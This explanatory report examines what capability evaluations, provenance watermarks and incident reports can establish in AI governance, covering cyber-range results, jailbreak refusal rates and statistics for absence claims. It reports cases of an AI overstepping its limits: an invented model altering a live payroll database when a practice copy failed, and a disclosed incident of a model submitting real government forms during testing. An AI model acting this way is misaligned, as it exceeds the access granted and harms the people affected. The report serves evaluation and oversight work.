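# Capability evaluations, content provenance and incident reporting in AI governance: what each can and cannot establish

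## Three governance tools and the claims they are asked to support

Governments and companies that try to manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use three main kinds of evidence. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. These tests mostly cover tasks that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. Content provenance is information about where a picture, recording or text came from, including whether an AI system made it. Incident reporting means documenting cases in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it, and passing them on to people who can act on them.

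Companies and governments base major decisions about releasing models partly on evaluations, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

### An invented case

Suppose a company called Larkfield trains a new model, Wren, which writes software and makes short videos. Larkfield is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually identify frontier developers by how much computation they use to train a model.

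Before Wren is released, Larkfield's testers assess how much it would help a criminal. They start with a threat model, an account of who could use the model to cause which harm, and by what steps. In theirs, a person with modest skills uses Wren to enter a hospital's network and lock its patient records. The testers build 200 practice networks and have Wren attack each one, and it gets into 12. An outside firm hired by Larkfield adds some red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and adapt their methods to the system. Larkfield's managers read both sets of results and decide to release Wren with safeguards, measures that limit what a deployed model will do or who may use it. They could also have held it back or opened it to a few customers first. The developer and its contractor produce this evidence about the model before the public has access to it. The managers are the first to rely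 on the evidence, followed by regulators and customers.

Every video that Wren makes carries a provenance record and a watermark. The provenance record is a signed statement attached to the file that describes how it was made and edited. The watermark is a hidden statistical signal that Wren puts into the pixels and that a matching detector can find later. (In audio, as Bengio and colleagues explain, the signal is in the sound wave, and in text it is a slight bias in word choice and style.) A month after release, somebody posts a Wren video of a flooded shopping street. A newspaper editor deciding whether to print a still from it runs the file through a detector. The evidence concerns a single file. Larkfield's software created this evidence when it generated the video, but the editor relying on it may never have heard of Larkfield.

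In the fourth month, an accountancy firm asks Wren to test a change on a practice copy of its payroll database. The copy fails to load. Wren finds the live database and makes the change there, and 300 people receive the wrong pay. The firm tells Larkfield, whose engineers use their logs to reconstruct what the model did and send an account to a state office. Most people would call this an incident, though each law has its own definition. If the live database had refused the connection, this would have been a near miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. An incident report describes an event after it has happened. The developer usually writes it, often with help from the user who noticed the harm. Regulators, other developers with similar models, and testers deciding what to test for next all rely on it.

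A real incident closely resembles the payroll story. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed an incident that occurred while it was testing a model. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It did this 20 times in May and August, each time with an incomplete visa application, and the department processed none of them. The invented case, in which the test comes first and the incident months later, is therefore a simplification. Testing itself can cause incidents, and so can internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company.

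### Claims, errors and samples

An *existence claim* is a claim that something is present or has happened at least once, such as "Wren can break into a network of this type." An *absence claim* is a claim that something is absent or rarer than a stated rate, such as "Wren gives harmful help in fewer than one in 100 of the cases where someone asks for it." *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out how evidence accumulates differently for the two. One harmful output that testers can reproduce bears directly on an existence claim. Its weight depends on the chance that the procedure would have produced such a finding by mistake. If that chance is one in 20, and a capable model would have produced the finding, the finding multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 20.

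The weight of an absence claim depends on how many requests testers try and how rare the harm is. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 100, the chance that 299 independent requests all come back clean is just under 5 percent (0.99^299), so a clean run of that length is decent evidence against a harm rate that high. If the model gives a harmful answer to only one request in 10,000, the same clean run occurs about 97 percent of the time, so a tester learns almost nothing from it about whether the rarer harm exists.

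Claims about capability can also be lower bounds or upper bounds. A *lower bound* is a claim that the model can do at least this much. For example, Wren entered 12 practice networks, so it can enter at least those 12. An *upper bound* is a claim that the model can do no more than this, or does it no more often than a stated rate. An example is "Wren cannot enter a network with a real hospital's defences." It is easy to move from a lower bound to an upper bound without noticing. Developers and regulators increasingly work with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that these arguments often rest on the premise that a model which shows no dangerous capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. Accepting this premise means treating a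 test result as an upper bound. Whether the premise holds depends heavily on elicitation, which is the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training, the number of attempts and the computing budget.

Each of the three tools can mislead in two ways. A *false positive* is a finding of something that is not there, and a *false negative* is a failure to find something that is there. A provenance detector gives a false positive when it labels a genuine phone video as Wren's work, and a false negative when it misses a Wren video because someone has cropped and compressed it. In a capability evaluation, it is a false positive if testers credit Wren with a break-in when it only found a password they had left in a file, and a false negative if they stop testing just before an attempt that would have worked. In incident reporting, it is a false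 positive if a firm blames Wren for a clerk's mistake, and a false negative if nobody notices a payroll error that Wren made.

To judge how much to trust a detector's alarm, the newspaper editor needs to know both the detector's error rates and the *base rate*, the share of cases in which the thing being detected is present. If 100 of 10,000 videos are AI-made, the base rate is 1 percent. Suppose the detector catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 genuine ones, or 1 percent. Fewer than half of its 189 alarms are right. On 10,000 videos of which half are AI-made, the same detector would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 50 false ones.

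A *selection effect* is a distortion caused by how cases reach the people who study them. If only firms with careful logs notice and report Wren's errors, those firms will look the most accident-prone. Selection also changes base rates. An editor who checks only videos that already look odd works with a higher base rate than a platform that scans every upload, so the editor has more reason to trust the same alarm.

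### Why governments lean on these tools

Developers know far more than the officials who oversee them about which data went into their models, what safety problems arose during development and how the models did in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this information stays private, partly for legitimate reasons such as protecting intellectual property and security. Outsiders cannot easily reproduce it, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public.

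*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites figures for the gap from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they disclose. The average score was 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for risk mitigation and 15 percent for the effects of models once in use.

Bommasani and colleagues also look at how companies in other industries handled what they knew privately. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI developers, many of which have published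 safety plans. They conclude from these cases only that when the public depends on a company's account of its own product, it needs some way to check that account.

Even full disclosure would leave a problem, because developers do not fully understand their models either. They cannot always predict what a newly trained model will do, and Bengio and colleagues find that developers cannot yet offer robust, quantified assurances that it will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Officials who write rules now are therefore doing so before the science is settled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an "evidence dilemma", a term that earlier reviews had also used. Governments that respond too soon may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may expose society to serious harm.

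Legal thresholds illustrate the first danger. The European Union's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by using more computation when the model answers a question, which the threshold does not count. Major legislation typically takes years to draft and put into effect, while the best systems improve from month to month.

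The California working group proposes "trust but verify" as an answer to both the information gap and the dilemma. Developers, who have the expertise, design their own safety practices and publish their reasoning. Independent testing, legal protection for whistleblowers and reports of harm give people outside the company the means to check what it says. California built its 2025 frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, on this pattern, and Ziosi presents the law chiefly as a way of generating evidence for later policy. New York and Illinois have followed, so three states now have legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

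How much the arrangement verifies depends on who does the checking. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that policymakers are turning to a new profession of AI evaluators who audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them. Bommasani and colleagues would class a tester hired by the developer as a second party. They value third-party evaluation partly because the evaluators can work without commercial or contractual ties to the developer. By that standard, the outside firm in the Larkfield case is a contractor, however good its work. Critics of disclosure rules worry instead about "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal but change nothing else. The working group replies that disclosure needs clear standards and a plan for using the information collected.

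Incident reporting suits the dilemma particularly well because a regulator does not have to list every harm in advance. It can ask for reports of damage to life, property or finances and learn from them. Aviation has long worked this way, with NASA collecting confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues propose mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They warn that even mandatory systems can have low compliance, as with the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. Hoefer expects a growing body of reports to show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them.

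Provenance addresses a smaller version of the same information gap. Larkfield can check its own records to see whether Wren made the flood video. The editor has no access to those records and must rely on information attached to the file or on what a detector can find in it.

The table sets out the claims that people most often rest on each tool.

| Tool | Object | Moment | Claim that people usually rest on it |
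|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | A model | Before release, and again when the model changes | The model cannot give serious help with a stated harm, so it is safe enough to release |
| Provenance record or watermark | A file | Added when software makes or edits the file; checked when someone comes across it | An AI system made this content, or a camera did |
| Incident report | An event | After harm, a crossed limit or a near miss | This is what went wrong; for many reports together, this is how often it happens and which safeguards work |

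## What a model's success on a dangerous task establishes

Wren, the invented model, got into 12 of Larkfield's 200 practice networks. The meaning of that result depends on how the testers obtained it, because a capability evaluation has several steps, and each involves an assumption that the final score does not show.

### The steps of an evaluation

The first step is the threat model. Larkfield's testers assumed that an attack on a hospital's records was worth testing for, and that a criminal of modest skill would attempt it roughly as they described. Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to miss some routes to harm, partly because a model learns from far more varied material than any human expert and may be good at things nobody thinks to check.

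Testers cannot attack a real hospital, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer substitutes, and assume that these are difficult for the same reasons as the real task. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a model correctly answers 60 percent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, testers can predict a similar score on other questions from that set. This prediction does not cover real attacks, which are not drawn from the set. A proxy also becomes less useful once a model gets a perfect score. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so testers can no longer use that benchmark to distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a stronger model.

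Evaluators also choose how to elicit the model's abilities, including whether to switch off its safeguards. Weak elicitation mainly makes failures hard to interpret. When the model succeeds, the doubt is whether an attacker could supply a comparable setup. If Wren broke in only with the help of software that took Larkfield's engineers three months to write, its success is poor evidence that a criminal of modest skill could use it to do the same.

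To score the attempts, the testers have to decide what counts as success and whether to report the best attempt, the average or the share that worked. They also assume that the model reached the goal by using the skill they meant to test, not by a shortcut such as a leftover password.

Finally, evaluators compare the score with a threshold that the developer fixed in advance, so that nobody can change it after seeing the result. The top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, is called Critical. A model can reach it in cybersecurity in two ways. One is to find and develop working "zero-day" exploits, which are attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker, at all severity levels and in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention. The other is to devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets,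 given only a high-level goal.

A threshold like this rests on the assumption that danger rises sharply at about the level it describes. People can also agree on the wording in advance and still disagree later about what counts as "hardened". OpenAI handled this uncertainty cautiously with GPT-6 Astra, announcing before the release that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. That is a much weaker claim than "this model is Critical", so a company can make it and act on it sooner.

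### The argument for a lower bound

Success on a task proves a lower bound on a model's capability, because a model that has completed a task is able to complete it. Barnett and Thiergart stated this argument early and clearly. One success is enough, so Wren's 188 failures do not weaken the argument. Doubts about elicitation do not weaken it either, since better prompts or a bigger budget could only add to what the testers have already seen.

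Barnett and Thiergart call a model's success on a dangerous task conclusive evidence that it can do at least that much. This is true if the success is genuine and the model's own work, not something the testers accidentally did for it. Repeating the run and reading the logs removes most of the doubt. That lower bound applies only to the model with the tools and starting position used in the test, so a tester who leaves out those conditions when reporting the result claims more than the evidence supports.

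In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a small company network. The institute, a government research body that tests advanced models, stated the test conditions when it described the result. It concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the institute could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

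### The Zero Energy test

The institute then built a harder test, Zero Energy. It is a cyber range, a complete simulated network that a model has to attack by itself, and it imitates the systems of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no weak route that its designers planted for models to find. The institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

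The AI Security Institute reported on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that these two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never solved it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
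| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) corrects some coverage that compared those five hours with five months of human work. The humans spent the five months building the network, and nobody has published a time for human attackers trying to break into it.

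Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra has a high success rate on this network. If its true rate were 78 percent and the runs were independent, it would have had only about a one in 20 chance of such a streak (0.78^12). But because all 12 runs were on the same network, they give little indication of how many other companies' networks the model could enter. Larkfield's invented test, by contrast, makes one attempt at each of 200 networks.

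Several conditions of the test affect what the result supports, and they do so in different ways.

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results still give a lower bound on the models' ability, but they support only limited conclusions about the public product. The institute says the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on.

The setup error is a bigger problem because it changed the task. A misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They still had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The result therefore shows that the models can get from a foothold to full compromise of this network, but it is weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

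Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the test provides no evidence on whether the models could avoid detection by such a team, keep their access or do real damage on a live network. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. As Thesis9 points out, this gave the models fewer ways to break in but also less to navigate. The models also had no internet access, which probably made the task harder.

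The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and expects that the models can do more. It also says the result supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the Critical level, by the second of the two routes. There is a strong case for the word "new" in that definition, because there was no planted route to find and the institute saw the models form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its ranges before. "End-to-end" is a more generous description, because the models had a head start.

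### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the abstract quality it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have long argued over what intelligence tests measure. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, applies it to GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Developers report GPQA scores as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning", and Anthropic reported a score of 87 percent for one of its models. A reader might take that score to mean that the model reasons like a graduate student, can write a research paper, or can help with school homework. These are very different claims based on the same multiple-choice answers. Reuel doubts that GPQA is good evidence even for the first, since it covers only three subjects and may not test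 reasoning.

Reuel separates this from two related checks. *Criterion validity* is whether scores match a known standard or predict real-world outcomes. *External validity* is whether the result carries over to other settings. For a cyber range, the natural criterion would be how the same model performs in authorised attacks on live networks.

The Zero Energy test measures a fairly concrete ability. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the aim as testing whether models can find and exploit an attack path by themselves in a company network that has been through a security review. The range tests this almost directly, which is a real advantage over exam questions. People who shorten the finding to "can hack companies" are claiming more than the test measured.

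How capable a model appears depends heavily on the choice of proxy. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol averages 94 percent on individual network-attack tasks and 85 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The same model never solved Zero Energy, so judging it by the short tasks alone would have overestimated its performance on the full network.

Part of the explanation may be that small failure rates compound over many steps. The Last Ones has 32 steps. A model that succeeds at each step 94 percent of the time, with no retries, would finish all 32 only about 14 percent of the time (0.94^32). Real models can retry, so this calculation doesn't predict their success rate, but it shows how a model can score well on individual steps and still fail to complete the whole task.

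GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent in both of Irregular's categories. On evasion (avoiding detection), it scored 52 percent, barely improving on GPT-5.6 Sol's 51. An active security team would test this ability, but Zero Energy had no such team. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

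This result is compatible with the institute's finding about the same model, since a failure against one target doesn't cancel a success against another. Irregular's targets may have been tougher, or the head start in Zero Energy may have made the difference. Either way, "hardened target" covers a wide range of networks, so a threshold that uses the phrase needs to specify which ones count.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

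One success is enough to establish a lower bound on a model's capability, but many uses require the model to succeed every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), all at Google, measured how large the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time can be. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

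The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, and they could get at least one answer right in every family of four variants. Kelly and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, under which a model passes a family only if all 16 of its answers are correct, four for each variant. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86 percent. The weakest of the 18 models scored 19 percent, although it could get at least one answer right in nearly every family.

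One wrong answer can lower the strict score sharply. Suppose a model gives 23 correct answers out of 24 in one family, and the wrong answer is on one variant. Its single-try accuracy is 96 percent. But if four of the six answers to that variant are drawn at random, the wrong answer is among them two times out of three, so the model's consistency score for that family is only 33 percent.

These numbers do not measure performance in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and most of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The numbers also do not show that people are more consistent than models. Individual people correctly answered about 91 percent of the original questions in the final set, but nobody tested their consistency across variants.

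On average, about half of the shortfall came from models answering a question correctly on some tries and wrongly on others. The other half came from particular questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, often while handling close variants without trouble. Running the same test repeatedly reveals the first kind of unreliability but not the second. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 straight successes on Zero Energy make it unlikely that its performance on that network is due to luck, but it could still fail every time on a slightly different network.

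Whether a model's best result or its success rate per attempt matters more depends on the threat model. An updated version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. At a 30 percent success rate, a criminal who can make ten independent attempts has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the best result matters more if failures have few consequences. If the first failure alerts the target's security team, the criminal may get only one try, and the success rate per attempt matters much more. At the time of the first Mythos test, the institute's ranges did not penalize a model for setting off alarms, so they more closely resembled attacks in which failures have few consequences.

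### From the task to the risk

Even if a model can do a dangerous task, concluding that it makes serious harm more likely requires further premises, and a capability evaluation provides only some of the evidence for them.

For the ability to be dangerous in practice, it has to carry over to real targets (external validity), and attackers have to be able to reach it. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and reports that it refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one request in 12 still got through. An attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again, but the safeguards would have to keep failing throughout a job that takes many hours, unless the attacker has a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly everything. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and,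 as Thesis9 reports, keeps a more permissive version for approved security users.

But someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without the company's filters and monitoring. The test with safeguards off is more relevant to that risk than the test with safeguards on. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who thought in 2024 that determined states could already steal the weights of leading models.

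The model must also give attackers something they could not get as easily elsewhere. Barnett and Thiergart note that skilled attackers may find it simpler to do the work themselves, unless a model offers new abilities or large savings. A median cost of $168 suggests large savings, but without a human team for comparison, the test cannot show how large. For the threat model with a criminal of modest skill, the useful comparison would be between people with the model and similar people without it, but Zero Energy tested the models working alone.

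Last, defenders must not gain enough to cancel out attackers' advantage. There is little evidence on this. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by the security vendor Alias Robotics, claims that the company's automated defender cut attackers' success rate to between 0 and 55 percent by changing the network's rules during the attack. Even if that result holds elsewhere, attackers would still succeed more than half the time at the top of the range.

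After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, Constantin reports. A lower bound on capability is enough to justify that advice, since a network's defences should at least withstand what a model has already done in a test. Predicting how many more attacks will succeed because of these models would also require all the other premises.

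## When failure on a test shows that a capability is absent

Larkfield's testers also give Wren a harder job, taking control of a water company's pumps, and Wren fails all 100 attempts. The managers would like to report that Wren cannot do it, but no number of failures proves that, since the next attempt might work. Failures can support an absence claim, which here means that Wren's true success rate is below a stated threshold. The true success rate is the share of attempts that would succeed if the testers could go on forever.

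### A test for a low success rate

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference) treats the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided statistical test. Testers choose a safety threshold, p<sub>0</sub>, and run n independent trials, of which k succeed. They start by assuming that the true success rate is p<sub>0</sub> or higher, and reject this assumption only if k or fewer successes would be very unlikely under it.

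The simplest case is a run with no successes. If the true rate is exactly p<sub>0</sub>, each trial fails with probability 1 − p<sub>0</sub>, and all n fail with probability (1 − p<sub>0</sub>)<sup>n</sup>. A higher rate would make a clean run even less likely, so p<sub>0</sub> itself is the hardest case to rule out. For 95 percent confidence, this probability must be no more than α = 0.05. Taking logarithms of (1 − p<sub>0</sub>)<sup>n</sup> ≤ α and dividing by ln(1 − p<sub>0</sub>), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

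n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p<sub>0</sub>).

For a threshold of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 298.07, so testers need 299 clean trials. For 0.1 percent they need 2,995.

The same formula gives the highest success rate consistent with a run of failures, at 95 percent confidence. After 100 failures, that rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup>, or about 2.95 percent. A model with that rate would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in its next 100 attempts, so Larkfield's result is little reassurance if an attacker can make 100 attempts.

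The 95 percent is the chance that the test detects the capability in a model at the threshold, not the probability that Wren is below the threshold, which also depends on the base rate. Suppose that of every 100 models tested, 90 have a success rate of 1 percent and ten never succeed. The 299-trial test clears all ten and, on average, four or five of the 90, so nearly a third of the cleared models are at the threshold.

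The test can also be too harsh. A model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the 1 percent threshold, still has about a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials (1 − 0.999<sup>299</sup>) and so failing the test. If testers instead run 473 trials and allow one success, the confidence is still 95 percent, and the same model fails only about 8 percent of the time.

Testers also don't have to fix the number of trials in advance. In a sequential probability ratio test, they compare two candidate rates, say 1 percent and 0.1 percent, and update the odds between them after every trial. Each failure slightly raises the odds of the lower rate, and each success divides them by ten. They stop when the odds pass a limit chosen beforehand. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this gives the same guarantees as a fixed test with up to 40 percent fewer trials on average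 when the capability is absent. For these two rates, with about a 5 percent risk of each kind of error, a fixed test takes 628 trials and permits up to two successes, while a sequential one takes roughly 400 trials on average.

Repeating the ordinary test until the model fails every attempt weakens the evidence that the capability is absent. If evaluators run a 299-attempt test five times, a model with a 1 percent success rate has about a 22 percent chance of completing at least one run without a success.

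A similar problem arises when testers check many capabilities. If Wren is at the threshold for ten independent capabilities and Larkfield tests each at 95 percent confidence, Larkfield has a 40 percent chance of wrongly clearing at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities, so each of the ten tests is held to 0.5 percent and needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. The Simes correction ranks the ten p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.5 percent, the second with 1 percent, and so on up to 5 percent for the last. If any p-value is within its limit, testers can reject the hypothesis that all ten capabilities are at or above the threshold, but this alone does not clear each one.

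| Threshold for the success rate | Clean trials needed, one capability | Clean trials needed for each of ten capabilities (Bonferroni) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 51 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 52,981 |

Larkfield needs no correction if it will release Wren only when all ten capabilities are cleared. If one capability is at the threshold, its test will block the release at least 95 percent of the time. The correction matters when the company acts on each clearance separately, for example by dropping the safeguards for each capability that was cleared.

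Many published results fall short of these numbers. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Kaur audited eight sets of safety questions, the largest with 2,100, and found none big enough to support a 0.1 percent threshold. On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, a model that complies with one request in 1,000 would still show no failures 59 percent of the time.

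Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless. Seven of the eight sets are large enough for a 1 percent threshold, and a run on AdvBench with no harmful answers puts the rate of such answers below 0.57 percent at 95 percent confidence. A developer can publish that bound without further testing, and it is more informative than saying only that testers saw no harmful answers.

A developer needs stronger evidence when being wrong would be worse. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. A clean result then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 clean trials if the test has to distinguish a harm rate of 1 percent from half that rate, and 92,097 if it has to distinguish 0.01 percent from half that rate.

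### From one attempt to a campaign

An attacker who can try 1,000 times is a danger even if each attempt has only a tiny chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts stays below 1 percent only if the success rate per attempt is about 0.001 percent or lower. Showing that directly would take about 300,000 trials without a single success.

Evaluators need far fewer attempts if they divide a task into stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a 2024 test of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on a four-stage task. The testers started each model ten times from the beginning of each stage, and each model failed all 40 attempts. Forty failures on the whole task would rule out only success rates above 8.8 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. But a model with an 8.8 percent chance of passing each stage would complete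 all four in a single run about 0.006 percent of the time (0.088<sup>4</sup>).

How many attempts this makes safe depends on whether the model keeps its progress when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that if every failure sends the model back to the start, it could make 169 attempts and still have less than a 1 percent chance of finishing. A sharper, computer-assisted calculation raises this to 185. If the model keeps its progress after each stage, the limit is ten. The test record is the same in both cases, so a developer who quotes 169 or 185 is assuming that every failure sends the model back to the start, and the 40 failures provide no evidence for that.

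Multiplying the stages' pass rates also assumes that no shared cause links them. Suppose a task has two stages, and the model passes both when the target runs software it handles well, which is the case in 8 percent of campaigns, and fails both otherwise. Testing the stages separately would give a pass rate of 8 percent for each, and multiplying these gives 0.64 percent, but the true chance of passing both is 8 percent. The calculation also breaks down if the model can find a route that skips a stage, or if the testers' starting points differ from the ones it would reach by itself.

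### What more trials cannot fix

The formulas assume independent trials, but test questions often come in families of related variants. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 25 variants of each question and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. In that case, 299 failures with no successes count as about 88 independent failures, and the upper bound on the success rate rises from 1 percent to a little over 3 percent. The correction is approximate, but correlation of this kind always makes a run of failures weaker evidence that the capability is absent.

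Testers can also miscount their trials. An expert who sends a model 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial would mean starting over, ideally with a different expert.

Even with independent trials, the bound holds only for the tasks, prompts, tools and budget in the test. A run of 299 failures on one practice network is little evidence that the model would fail on a similar one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) also point out in *Declare and Justify* that failure on a proxy task rules out the real task only if success on the proxy is necessary for it. If there is another way to do the damage, a model could fail the proxy every time and still be dangerous.

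Evaluators run no trials for threats that nobody thought of or with tools that don't exist yet, although people may use a model for years after the test. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide to structured safety arguments, gives the example of GPT-2, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But the guide says it is hard to rule out that later scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, could make an AI system dangerous.

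### The elicitation gap

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what testers got out of a model and what somebody else could get with more effort. In a well-known early example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of the memory flaws in a security benchmark. Barnett and Thiergart recount that new scaffolding from a project called Naptime raised this to 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent with several, with no change to the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33 percent on a set of software tasks with light elicitation and 62.2 percent with heavy elicitation.

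More recent measurements focus on the computing budget, which evaluators count in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular reported that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 percent of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger limit cost around $10 on average.

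Attackers need no special skill to spend more tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on two simulated networks by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. Budgets also affect AISI's estimates of the longest task a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled human. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that for the leading models this rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

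Results on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, show how badly a small token budget can mislead. No model the institute tested could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. One version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, but a tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures for that version. After 299 such failures, the formula would have given a success rate below 1 percent, which would have been correct for runs that stop at 10 million tokens.

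The gap varies widely outside cybersecurity. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models much larger compute budgets than published tests typically use.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
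| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

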